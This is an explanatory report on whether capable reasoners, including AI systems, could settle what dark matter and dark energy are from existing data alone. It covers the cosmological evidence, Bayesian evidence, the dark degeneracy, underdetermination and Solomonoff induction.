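# Can intelligence alone settle open empirical questions? Dark matter, dark energy and the need for new observation

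## What is the question, and what is known about dark matter and dark energy?

Dark matter and dark energy are the two largest ingredients of the universe in the standard model of cosmology. Dark matter neither gives off nor absorbs light, and astronomers know of it through its gravity, which holds galaxies and clusters of galaxies together. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Cortês, Lahav and Liddle (2026) put the shares at roughly 5% ordinary matter, 25% dark matter and 70% dark energy in *Cosmological Parameters*, a chapter of the Particle Data Group's standard reference for particle physicists. Those shares vary by only a percentage point or two between data sets. No laboratory experiment has verified dark matter or dark energy, and nobody knows what dark matter is made of or why dark energy is there.

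Physicists have mostly expected better instruments to answer such questions. A sufficiently capable reasoner, human or machine, might not need them if existing data from telescopes and detectors already contain the answers. That possibility drew wide attention in 2026, when AI systems began to prove famous theorems. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a century-old question about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Some physicists now worry that their field is next. The New York Times' *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* describes the astrophysicist Janna Levin, who is hurrying to finish a project so that its date will show that no AI could have done it first.

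The usual reply is that physics differs from mathematics in what counts as success. A valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, but a theoretical physicist argues in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that a consistent physical theory may describe a universe other than ours. The essay's example is quantum gravity, where theorists have elaborate frameworks, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lack the experimental evidence to choose among them. Theorists interviewed for Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reported very fast gains in calculation, but the article still describes their field as "bound to the real world through experiment".

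Others see more room for thought alone. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* says that an automated scientist in a laboratory must wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish, while mathematics and theoretical physics have far fewer such bottlenecks. The US Department of Energy hopes that its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, will produce a system that would "propose theoretical extensions consistent with all data". Peter Woit of Columbia University, who quotes that hope in *Some Notes on AI*, finds it unpromising. Even if the programme succeeded, it might not show which theory is correct, because incompatible theories can be consistent with the same data.

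People in this dispute mean quite different things by "solve". In this report, to *settle* a question means to support one answer so strongly that informed people who began with different reasonable opinions come to agree. The *strong claim* is that a sufficiently capable reasoner could use data already recorded to settle what dark matter and dark energy are. The *modest claim* is that such a reasoner would still need new data, but could choose it better, manage with much less of it and get it sooner. The *sceptical claim* is that a lack of observations limits progress on these questions, so more intelligence alone would change little.

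Many critics reject the strong claim without holding the sceptical one. The Science 2.0 essay predicts that AI will do a lot for physics and denies only that it can settle a question about nature by computation alone. This is consistent with the modest claim. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* comes closer to the sceptical claim when it calls physics, at some level, "AI-proof".

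### The evidence for dark matter

The oldest evidence for dark matter comes from orbits. A star orbiting a galaxy's centre at distance r has a speed v given by v² = GM/r, where M is the mass inside its orbit and G is Newton's gravitational constant. If most of a galaxy's mass were near the centre, as most of its light is, stars farther out would orbit more slowly. In the 1970s Vera Rubin and others found that stars in the outskirts move much faster than this predicts.

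A similar argument applies within the Milky Way. *Dark Matter* (Baudis and Profumo, 2025), another Particle Data Group review, gives the speed of a circular orbit at the Sun's distance from the centre as about 233 kilometres per second. If all the Galaxy's mass lay inside the Sun's orbit, a star near the Sun would need √2 times that speed, about 330 kilometres per second, to escape the Galaxy. The measured escape speed is about 528 kilometres per second (another recent estimate is 485), so a great deal of mass must lie farther out, where there are few stars.

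Mass also bends light, an effect called gravitational lensing. It distorts the images of distant galaxies, and astronomers can use the distortions to map the mass in front of those galaxies, whether or not it shines. In the best-known case, the Bullet Cluster, two clusters of galaxies have passed through each other. Their hot gas, which makes up most of their ordinary matter, collided and lagged behind, but lensing shows that most of the mass carried on with the galaxies. That mass therefore seldom collides with itself. Baudis and Profumo use merging clusters and the shapes of certain galaxies to derive an upper limit of 0.47 square centimetres of collision area per gram. At that limit, a dark matter particle would collide, on average, less than once every two times it crossed a layer containing one gram of dark matter per square centimetre.

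A third line of evidence is the cosmic microwave background, the light that the young universe released when its hot plasma cooled into neutral atoms. Before then, ordinary matter and light behaved as a single fluid, which oscillated in the gravitational wells that dark matter had formed. The pressure of light pushed back on ordinary matter but not on dark matter, so the two affected the pattern of slightly hotter and cooler patches in the sky differently. Cosmologists can calculate the density of each from that pattern. The Planck satellite values that Cortês and colleagues recommend give 5.4 grams of dark matter for every gram of ordinary matter.

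The same light shows how smooth the early universe was, which gives perhaps the simplest argument for dark matter. When the light was released, the density of ordinary matter varied from place to place by about one part in 100,000. Such variations grow in proportion to the expansion of space, and space has since stretched about a thousandfold. Ordinary matter alone would therefore vary by only about 1% today, as Baudis and Profumo calculate, and there would be no galaxies. Dark matter allows galaxies to form because light pressure never held it back. Its density variations started growing earlier, and its gravity later pulled ordinary matter into the denser regions.

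All four arguments assume that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, holds on the scales in question. Astronomers observe ordinary matter or light and use the theory to calculate how much mass would account for what they see. One could instead change the law of gravity and leave out the extra matter. Baudis and Profumo report that theories of this kind usually reproduce the effects over a limited range of scales and fail on the largest. They have particular trouble with the pattern of the microwave background, the growth of structure and the Bullet Cluster. These failures make a strong case against the existing theories of modified gravity, but a weaker one against theories nobody has thought of yet.

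Gravity also reveals little about what dark matter is, because it acts on mass regardless of what the mass consists of. Cortês and colleagues remark that, for an astrophysicist, a single number, the density, completely specifies cold dark matter. Someone who wants to build a detector must also know how dark matter interacts with atoms. *A Primer on Dark Matter* (2024) states that almost all proposed candidates take part in some process besides gravity, and that those processes could leave signatures in the laboratory or subtle ones in the sky. No experiment has yet confirmed such a signature.

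### The accelerating universe

Dark energy became part of cosmology through observations of exploding stars. A Type Ia supernova is the thermonuclear explosion of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun. Some of these explosions are brighter than others, but astronomers can predict each one's true peak brightness from how its light rises and fades, with a remaining scatter of 10–15%. They compare this with its apparent brightness to find its distance. The redshift, the stretching of the light on its way here, shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion. Astronomers can therefore reconstruct the history of the expansion from supernovae at different distances.

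In 1998 two teams found that the expansion was speeding up, although everyone had expected the gravity of matter to slow it. Distant supernovae were fainter, and so farther away, than a slowing universe would allow. The result was less surprising than popular accounts suggest. Weinberg and White (2025), in *Dark Energy*, recount that by the mid-1990s the simplest model, with matter alone, already fitted the data badly, and that several papers had pointed out how a new term in Einstein's equations would help. Soon after the supernova result, measurements of the microwave background showed that space is very nearly flat. Flatness requires a particular total density, called the critical density, and matter supplies only about 30% of it. Something else had to supply the other 70% or so, which matched the share indicated by the supernovae.

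The term "dark energy" means only that the expansion of the universe is accelerating and that something is causing it. Weinberg and White call this usage common but inexact, a catch-all that covers both a new form of energy and a failure of general relativity at very large distances.

If it is a form of energy, physicists describe it by its *equation of state*, w, the ratio of its pressure to its density. In general relativity pressure is a source of gravity too, and a component whose pressure is sufficiently negative (w below −1/3) drives space apart. The simplest candidate is the cosmological constant, Λ (lambda), a term that Einstein first put into his equations to keep the universe static. It amounts to a fixed energy in every cubic metre of empty space, and its w is exactly −1. For any constant w, the density changes with the size of the universe, a, as

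ρ ∝ a^(−3(1 + w)).

Ordinary and dark matter have w = 0, so their density falls as the cube of a. At w = −1 the exponent is zero, and the density never changes. With w = −0.9, dark energy would have been about 23% denser than it is now when the universe was half its present size. It is hard to distinguish w = −0.9 from w = −1 because matter was by far the larger component then. To let w change over time, cosmologists commonly write w(a) = w0 + wa(1 − a), where a = 1 today, w0 is the present value of w, and wa measures how much w changes. A cosmological constant has w0 = −1 and wa = 0.

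### The standard model and its unit of misfit

The Lambda-CDM model combines a cosmological constant with cold dark matter, where "cold" means that the particles moved slowly when galaxies began to form. It also assumes that space is flat. Its basic form has six adjustable numbers, and Cortês and colleagues write that it gives an excellent fit to thousands of precise data points. Fitting so much data with so few numbers is a large part of why nearly all cosmologists accept it as a description. The fit has some discrepancies, which cosmologists debate using a unit called *sigma*.

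Sigma measures how far a result lies from a baseline theory's prediction, in multiples of the typical chance error. If the baseline is correct and the errors follow the usual bell curve, a deviation of 2 sigma or more occurs about once in 20 tries, 3 sigma about once in 370, and 5 sigma less than once in a million. Particle physicists ask for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. In recent data, the behaviour of dark energy differs from that of a cosmological constant by 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which supernova catalogue the analysts use. This spread matters because sigma accounts for an instrument's faults only to the extent that analysts have recognised them and included them in the error estimate.

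### Existence, behaviour and identity

"What is dark matter?" combines three questions: whether dark matter exists, how it behaves, and what it is made of or why it is there at all. Science has made very uneven progress on them.

The evidence that dark matter exists is about as good as the evidence for general relativity on cosmic scales. Its behaviour is known in outline. It is cold, long-lived and electrically neutral or very nearly so, and it rarely collides. Its identity is almost entirely unknown. Neutrinos make up between 0.5% and 1.6% of the matter that is not ordinary, according to Baudis and Profumo. Candidates for the rest include *WIMPs* (weakly interacting massive particles, long the favourite), axions, which would be far lighter, and black holes left over from the first moments of the universe. The general limits on the mass of a single constituent run from about 10⁻²² electronvolts,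 for one broad class of particles, to about five times the mass of the Sun, a range of nearly 90 powers of ten.

Several independent kinds of measurement have established that the universe's expansion is accelerating. For Weinberg and White, the most important questions about dark energy are whether the acceleration comes from a new component or a breakdown of general relativity, and, if it is a component, whether its density is constant. A cosmological constant fits naturally into Einstein's equations, but *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (Avila, Mena-Fernández and Vincenzi, 2025) identifies two things about it that nobody has explained. It is far smaller than particle physics would lead one to expect for the energy of empty space, and its density today is close to that of matter. Measuring w as −1 with greater precision would not explain either. Similarly, cosmologists know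 the density of ordinary matter to about 1%, but no theory can predict it even to within orders of magnitude.

Recorded data have provided a great deal of evidence that dark matter and dark energy exist, and a fair amount about how they behave. The strong claim is bold because it concerns what they are and where they came from, and the same data have so far provided the least evidence on those questions.

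### Weighing theories with Bayes' rule

Whether a body of data settles a question depends on how strongly it favours one theory over its rivals, and on where people stood beforehand. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. For theories A and B and data D, its odds form is

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

The first ratio on the right is the *prior odds*, how much more probable A seemed than B before the data came in. The second is the ratio of the *likelihoods*, the probability of the observed data under each theory. Their product is the *posterior odds*, how much more probable A seems than B after the data are taken into account.

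Suppose a detector registers a signal that has a probability of 10% under theory A, a new particle, and 0.5% under theory B, ordinary background. The likelihood ratio is 20. A physicist who began with even odds now has odds of 20 to 1 for the particle, a probability of 95%. A colleague who began at 1 to 99 now has odds of 20 to 99, or 17%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same data but still disagree, so the question is not settled. If two more independent results come in, each as strong as the first, the combined ratio is 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. The two probabilities rise to 99.99% and 98.8%, so the physicists' starting points now hardly matter.

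Reports of experiments often leave out the prior. In September 2026 the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, a tank of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, announced a single unexplained event at 2.6 sigma, which means that known backgrounds would produce a result at least that odd about 0.5% of the time. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) instead describes this as roughly a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds could explain the event. The probability that backgrounds explain the event also depends on how well a dark matter particle would predict it, and on how plausible such a particle was to begin with. The sceptical colleague in the example saw a signal that background would produce only 0.5% of the time, and still thought background was the likelier explanation by about five to one.

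A better reasoner can improve several quantities in Bayes' rule by thinking of a new theory, calculating a likelihood that was too hard for others, or finding good grounds for changing a prior. None of this changes the data, and if two theories give the recorded data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

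## Can reasoning choose between theories that fit the same data?

A shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples, and thinking harder about the total will not reveal which the shopper bought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses this example to introduce *underdetermination*, where two or more incompatible theories fit all the available data. The observed total has a probability of 1 given any basket that costs $10, so the likelihood ratio between any two such baskets is 1 and the total does not change their relative odds.

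Some ties between theories arise only because the data set is small, and more data of the same kind will break them. Others arise from the kind of measurement, and will remain however much data of that kind is collected. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* from a kind of measurement if any two different values of it would give different probabilities to the possible results. The number of oranges is not identifiable from the total price, and a second copy of the receipt would not change that. It becomes identifiable if someone also weighs the bag (unless an orange weighs exactly twice as much as an apple).

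A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* extends the point to every possible analysis. Let T be the true theory, D the data, and Z anything that a person or machine computes from D. Then

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; D),

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. To see why this holds for a tie, write the probability of a result Z under theory A as

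P(Z | A) = Σ P(Z | D) × P(D | A),

where the sum runs over all the data sets that might have come up. The factor P(Z | D) describes the analysis and is the same whichever theory is true. If theories A and B give every data set the same probability, they must also give every result of every analysis the same probability. Someone who starts from even odds and has to name the true theory can then do no better than a coin toss.

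The inequality sets an upper limit, and real analyses often fall well below it. A better reasoner can recover information that a cruder method discarded. D must also include everything the reasoner draws on. For the strong claim, that means all of recorded science, which is far more than any cosmologist has put into one calculation. Two theories that fit one supernova catalogue equally well may be distinguishable once someone adds a result from nuclear physics.

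### How much data a small difference needs

Most rival theories differ at least slightly in their predictions. Suppose theory A predicts the value μA for some quantity and theory B predicts μB, and measurements scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a typical error σ. It is convenient to take the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because the logarithms for independent measurements add up. For one measurement x,

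ln [P(x | A) / P(x | B)] = [(x − μB)² − (x − μA)²] / 2σ².

If theory A is true, each measurement adds d²/2 on average to the log-odds in its favor, where d is the gap between the two theories' predictions divided by the measurement error, σ. When d is 0.2, each measurement adds an average of 0.02 units. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to ln 1,000, or 6.9 units, so a person who starts from even odds needs about 345 measurements. Chance typically moves the total by 3.7 units either way, so some runs of 345 will fall short of 1,000 to 1 and others will exceed it.

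| Gap between predictions, in errors | Average log-odds per measurement | Measurements for odds of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | about 345 |
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | about 34,500 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

No analysis of the same measurements can raise the average evidence per measurement above d²/2, where d is the gap between the two predictions in units of the measurement error. But a good physicist might think of a different quantity, for which the predictions differ by twice the measurement error, and settle the question in four measurements. If the two theories predict the same value for every quantity that anyone has measured, the data do not change the odds between them, and the only remedy is to measure something else.

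All of this assumes that the errors are independent. A miscalibrated instrument shifts every reading in the same direction, so averaging 345 readings does not remove the shift.

### The dark degeneracy

Cosmology has an exact tie of this kind. Kunz (2007), in *The dark degeneracy*, showed that gravity alone cannot determine how much of the dark universe is matter and how much is energy. The argument starts from Einstein's equations,

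Gμν = 8πG Tμν.

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime. On the right side, T gives the density, pressure and flow of energy and momentum at each point. It is the sum of the contributions from all the ingredients. Physicists can detect ordinary matter and light by means other than gravity, so they can measure those contributions separately and subtract them. They know the dark ingredients only through gravity, which depends on the sum.

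The round figures of the standard model show how the tie works. In units of today's critical density, dark matter has a density of 0.25/a³ and dark energy a constant density of 0.70, where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Now suppose instead that dark matter has a density of 0.15/a³ and dark energy one of 0.70 + 0.10/a³. The total is the same at every moment. So is the total pressure, because dark matter has none. The universe therefore expands in exactly the same way. The equation of state of this second dark energy is

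w = −0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10/a³),

which is −0.875 today and was about −0.47 when the universe was half its present size. An astronomer who assumes 25% dark matter will infer a cosmological constant from the expansion. A colleague who assumes 15% will infer a dark energy that has changed a good deal. Both fit the data perfectly. Kunz proved the general result: for any assumed amount of matter, some history of w reproduces the observed expansion. One could even do without separate dark matter and have a single dark fluid.

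Unlike a cosmological constant, the second dark energy could clump as matter does, so the growth of galaxies may not distinguish the theories. Whether it clumps depends on its *sound speed*, which measures how strongly its pressure resists compression. Kunz fitted models of this family to supernovae and the microwave background under two assumptions. With a sound speed equal to that of light, dark energy stays smooth, and the fit gave a definite density of matter. With a sound speed of zero, the fit gave only a lower limit, set by ordinary matter. The orbits of stars do not help either, because a star responds to all the mass inside its orbit, whatever that mass is.

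The usual shares of 25% dark matter and 70% dark energy rest partly on an assumption. Cosmologists can define dark energy as the part that does not clump, require that its density was negligible in the early universe, or adopt a specific theory. In the most popular theory, dark energy is a *scalar field*, which has a single value at each point in space and a sound speed equal to that of light. These choices are reasonable, but none of them follows from the gravitational data. A measurement that does not rely on gravity could replace these assumptions. If a detector or a collider revealed the dark matter particle, and physicists could establish how much of it there is and how its density has changed, they could subtract its contribution as they now subtract that of ordinary matter. *The dark degeneracy and interacting cosmic components* (2011) describes an interaction between the dark sector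 and known particles as the only hope of learning what the dark sector contains.

The example above arguably only changes labels, because something that thins out and clumps exactly like dark matter is dark matter. But the same freedom can also hide physical differences. In *Dark Degeneracy in DESI DR2*, Petri, Marra and von Marttens (2025) built two models that gave the same expansion history for the same parameter values. In one, dark energy evolves by itself. In the other, it is the energy of empty space, with w fixed at −1, but it slowly turns into dark matter or back again. They fitted both models to data from supernovae, the microwave background and the galaxy maps of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona.

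Both models fit the data better than Lambda-CDM, by similar margins. The evolving model lowered chi-squared, a measure of misfit, by 14.5, and the interacting model lowered it by 11.4. At their best-fitting settings, the data are only about five times as likely under the evolving model as under the interacting one. Yet the two models describe very different universes, with matter making up about 32% of the universe's total energy today in the evolving model and about 49% in the interacting one, though with a wide uncertainty.

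The growth of cosmic structure can separate these two models. The interacting model predicts that growth slowed sharply after the universe reached a little over half its present size. This conflicts with existing measurements, which Petri and colleagues did not include in their fit. But they could make this prediction only by setting the sound speed to the speed of light in both models and assuming that the energy transfer is uniform in space. They write that they deliberately chose these assumptions so that the models would not match in every prediction.

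In *Breaking the Dark Sector Degeneracy with Nonparametric Expansion–Growth Reconstruction*, You, Cai and Yang (2026) combined expansion and growth data to reconstruct both w and the energy transfer without choosing a formula for either in advance. They still had to neglect the clumping of dark energy and assume what the rate of transfer depends on. If it follows the density of dark matter, the data agree with Lambda-CDM to within 1 sigma. If it follows the density of dark energy, present data are too imprecise to give a useful answer, so in that case they could test the method only on simulated data. Results that rest on more assumptions can mislead, since according to *Reassessing Evidence for Dark-Sector Interactions with Dynamical Dark Energy and DESI DR2* (2026), apparent evidence for an energy transfer weakens substantially once the model also allows w to change, and adding the transfer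 then hardly improves the best fit.

Theories that fit the same data may also differ in their law of gravity, since a theorist can often move a term from one side of Einstein's equations to the other. A paper by You and colleagues points out that, in a large class of theories, a change of variables turns a modified law of gravity into ordinary gravity with an extra influence on matter. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) finds persistent underdetermination between modified gravity and dark energy, and warns that observable conditions in which they differ may be hard to find.

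### Duhem, Quine and the permanence of ties

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about how often rival theories fit the same data. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments, surroundings and other laws, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not which part. Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. They tried the same solution when Mercury strayed, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Newton's law was wrong in that case, and Einstein replaced it. Astronomers deciding between dark matter and modified gravity face the same choice between adding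 something unseen and changing the law.

In the mid-twentieth century, W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge. He argued that a person's beliefs form a connected web that meets experience only at its edges, and that someone willing to make large enough changes elsewhere can keep any belief "come what may". Larry Laudan later objected that this shows only what people could believe, not what it would be reasonable to believe. In Bayesian terms, a far-fetched rescue of a failed theory may restore its fit to the data, but it starts with a very low prior. The dark degeneracy is a more serious problem for science than Quine's argument because many physicists consider some of its rival descriptions reasonable.

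Ties between theories also differ in how long they last. Underdetermination is *transient* if the theories make different predictions but nobody has yet made the observation that would separate them. It is *permanent* if no possible observation could. A permanent example, made famous by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is Newton's mechanics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. A common response is to drop the claim about absolute motion, since the theory loses nothing without it. Kunz recommends something similar for cosmology: report the properties of the dark total and treat its division into dark matter and dark energy as a convenience. But that would hardly be enough for particle physicists. If a dark matter particle can strike a xenon atom, there is a fact about what dark matter is, even though we can't learn it from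 gravitational observations.

One kind of tie falls between these two cases and seems especially likely for dark energy. In *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, Wolf and Read (2025) consider theories whose predictions differ but can be arbitrarily close. They call this underdetermination "permanent" and use "strong" for exact equivalence. In the terms of the table above, the gap d is never zero, but however large a survey is, some models have a gap too small for it to detect.

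Wolf and Read's main example is a scalar field that rolls slowly down a slope of potential energy, as a ball rolls down a hill. Because w is close to −1, the field can have moved only a short way so far, so observations test only that short stretch of the slope. Two well-known models have slopes of almost the same shape there. Farther on, one slope drops below zero, and the universe eventually collapses. The other levels out into a valley, where the field settles and the acceleration ends without a collapse. Yet the two models' predictions for w0 and wa can be arbitrarily close. Wolf and Read argue that this problem will remain whether or not the recent hints of evolving dark energy are confirmed.

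Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025), in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, give a more general reason to expect this. Cosmological surveys record enormous amounts of data, but all they reveal about dark energy is a handful of numbers that describe the expansion and the growth of structure. Ferreira, Wolf and Read compare these numbers to the density and viscosity of water, which describe the liquid well but leave the nature of its molecules almost entirely undetermined. They think the prospects are better for dark matter, because physicists can also look for it with laboratory detectors and in gamma rays.

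### Can new observations always break a tie?

The best-known reply to the worry that theories could permanently fit the same data came from Laudan and Jarrett Leplin in 1991. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out its three premises: what counts as observable changes as instruments improve, scientists need background assumptions to derive predictions from a theory, and those assumptions change as researchers discard some and add others. So two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later, even if neither theory changes, and any judgement that they are equivalent is provisional.

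Laudan and Leplin also argued that evidence can support a hypothesis that does not predict it. The theory of continental drift implies that the climate of every region has changed over time and that the magnetism in old rocks should point in a different direction from that in new ones. Geologists confirmed the magnetic prediction, which supported continental drift and, through it, the claim about past climates, even though that claim by itself implies nothing about magnetism. A rival account of ancient climates with no link to drift would get no such support. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the two accounts fit the climate data equally well and the magnetic data favor the one linked to drift.

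Critics have answered that there may always be some tie between theories, even if no particular tie lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes John Earman's example of a tie that better instruments could not break. General relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that observers inside them could never tell apart, even if they lived forever, because light from the regions that differ would never reach them. Most philosophers accept a few cases like this, nearly all from highly mathematical physics, but do not conclude that most theories have such rivals.

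Wolf and Read argue that new kinds of observation will "almost certainly" not settle which theory of dark energy is right. Physicists have few ways to observe dark energy, and any further signals would be fainter than those they already use. A signal such as a new force would also rule out the simplest models in favour of more complicated ones, which have more adjustable numbers and so can more easily fit the same data. Their conclusion is a forecast, not a proof, and they make an exception for a revolution in the kinds of observation available to cosmologists. Laudan and Leplin's argument gives some reason to take that exception seriously. Ferreira and colleagues recount that in the 1950s cosmologists could not decide between the Big Bang and a universe that had always looked the same. Within about fifteen years, radio astronomy and the discovery of the microwave background had settled the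 question.

Laudan and Leplin's appeal to new instruments doesn't help the strong claim, which does without new data, but their appeal to new background knowledge does, because a reasoner can supply such knowledge by thought alone. If someone derived the sound speed of dark energy from a deeper theory that physicists had good grounds to accept, existing data might be enough to determine the split between dark matter and dark energy. Kunz names such a theoretical breakthrough as the alternative to detecting dark matter directly. Whether simplicity or mathematical consistency could ever provide good enough grounds for accepting such a theory is a separate question.

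### Missing information and missing computation

Two coded messages can look equally random, yet more intelligence could break only one of them. Suppose the first sender used a standard cipher with a short secret key. Almost every wrong key turns a page of coded text into nonsense, so the page already determines the message, and a codebreaker lacks only the computing power or insight to find it. The second sender used a random key as long as the message, and used it only once. Every message of that length is then equally compatible with the coded text, so no amount of intelligence could identify the one that was sent.

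Classical information theory does not capture the difficulty of the first message, because it assumes observers with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create usable information for any real observer. Their examples include AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, but finding them takes a great deal of work. Similarly, the axioms of mathematics already implied the Riemann hypothesis, and the 2026 proof needed no new facts about the world.

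This is compatible with the data-processing inequality. Computation can help a limited reasoner use more of the information in the data, but it cannot add information. When scientists lack computation, the problem is often that they cannot calculate a likelihood, the probability of the data under a theory. For example, two theories of dark matter may predict different patterns of small galaxies, while simulations are too crude to show the difference. Telescopes may already have recorded the decisive evidence, and a better reasoner could settle the matter without a new observation. If the two likelihoods are equal, a perfect simulation would only confirm that the data cannot distinguish the theories.

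Researchers often find it hard to know in advance which problem they have. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, separates questions that need a better idea from those whose answers left no record in the world or whose record has since been erased. It argues that a superintelligence "cannot recover bits the world no longer contains", and that people often learn that a question has no shortcut only by searching for one and failing.

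Sometimes, though, reasoning can show that information is missing. Kunz proved the dark degeneracy from equations that Einstein published in 1915, without any new observation. Many researchers had tried to measure w from supernovae without noticing that their answers depended on how much dark matter they assumed. A more capable reasoner might find more degeneracies like this one, and so keep astronomers from building larger surveys to measure something those surveys cannot identify.

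## How far can simplicity and consistency stand in for data?

When the data fit two theories equally well, only their prior odds can separate them. Defenders of the strong claim therefore need a way to find good priors by thought, and they appeal to simplicity and consistency. If simple theories deserve more trust, and the laws of nature are simple, a little data might be enough to identify those laws. Many theories that look possible also turn out to contradict themselves or well-tested physics, so a good enough reasoner could discard them without new observations.

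### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, turned the preference for simplicity into a formula. Solomonoff treated observations as a long string of zeros and ones, and each theory as a computer program that prints such a string. A theory whose shortest program is K bits long gets a prior weight of about 2^(−K). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains the weight as a matter of coin tosses: it is the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is

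M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p, without superfluous bits at the end, whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. To predict the next bit, a reasoner compares M for the two ways in which the string could continue.

Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so a theory that takes 20 more bits to write than its rival starts about a million to one behind. But if the two theories' predictions differ by twice the measurement error, about seven measurements are enough to offset those odds.

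Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the theorem behind the method's reputation. Suppose a program of K bits produces the observations, and a reasoner's surprise at each new bit is −log₂ of the probability the reasoner had given that bit. Over any length of time, the Solomonoff reasoner's total surprise exceeds that of someone who knew the true program by at most K. This is because the true program is one of the terms summed in M, so M is never less than 2^(−K) times the probability that the true program gives. If that program is deterministic, someone who knew it would never be surprised, so the Solomonoff reasoner can give the actual next bit a probability below 1/2 at most K times, even if the string never ends.

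Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, suggests in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the true laws of physics might take "500 bits, or whatever the size". On that estimate, 500 such mistakes would be enough, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. This is the best case for the strong claim. Recorded science contains many billions of times more than 500 bits, so physicists may still not know what dark matter is because they have used their data poorly.

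The theorem guarantees less than this, for two reasons. First, K has to cover everything needed to print the observations, including the laws, the observer's location and the workings of the instruments. Yudkowsky's 500 bits are for a program that simulates the entire universe, and it takes many more bits to pick out what one telescope records. Second, the theorem limits how many mistakes the reasoner makes, but not when they happen. Someone who watches apples for a century and assumes that everything accelerates downwards at the same constant rate will predict the apples very well, but will start making mistakes on first looking at the Moon.

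Nobody can carry out the procedure exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable method can replace it perfectly. For any prediction method that a computer can run, including even the most advanced AI system, we can build a string by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can produce this string by running the method, yet the method never does better on it than a coin toss. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) concludes from this that every computable statistical procedure makes infinitely many errors on some strings.

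A program's length also depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary language, "print zeros for ever" is shorter than "print ten zeros, then ones". But one could design a language in which the second instruction is basic and the first takes several lines, and a reasoner who used it might expect the next bit to be a one. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction reply that a translator of fixed length connects any two such languages, so reasoners who use them will almost surely converge in their predictions, given enough data. However, the translator may be long. If it takes 1,000 bits, the choice of language can change a program's length by more than the entire length of a 500-bit law.

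Neth's main objection is that this reply works only for the exact, uncomputable method. Two computable approximations may each rule out patterns that the other allows, in which case the same data can lead them towards complete disagreement. This is a serious problem for the strong claim, which depends on reasoners who use such approximations coming to agree.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the universal prior as highly intuitive because it favours simple theories without discarding any that fit the data. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the method succeeds. The guarantee of eventual success comes from giving every computable theory some weight, and it holds for many ways of distributing that weight, so it does not show that simpler theories are more often true.

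### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story about how much a civilisation could learn from little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a code, transmitting about four million bits over six weeks. After years of work, two explanations remain, that the bits are a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that they describe a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule). Ten years later a second picture arrives, and its first 128 bits refute the known automaton theories. A third picture forces a major revision of the remaining theory. The people in the story work out a great deal by thought, but they too need new data to choose between their two best theories, which fits the modest claim better than the strong one.

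Yudkowsky then concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might favor Newtonian mechanics. It might even guess general relativity from the first frame, if it saw a bent blade of grass. Yudkowsky does not claim that it would know the theory to be true. He also grants that a new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with.

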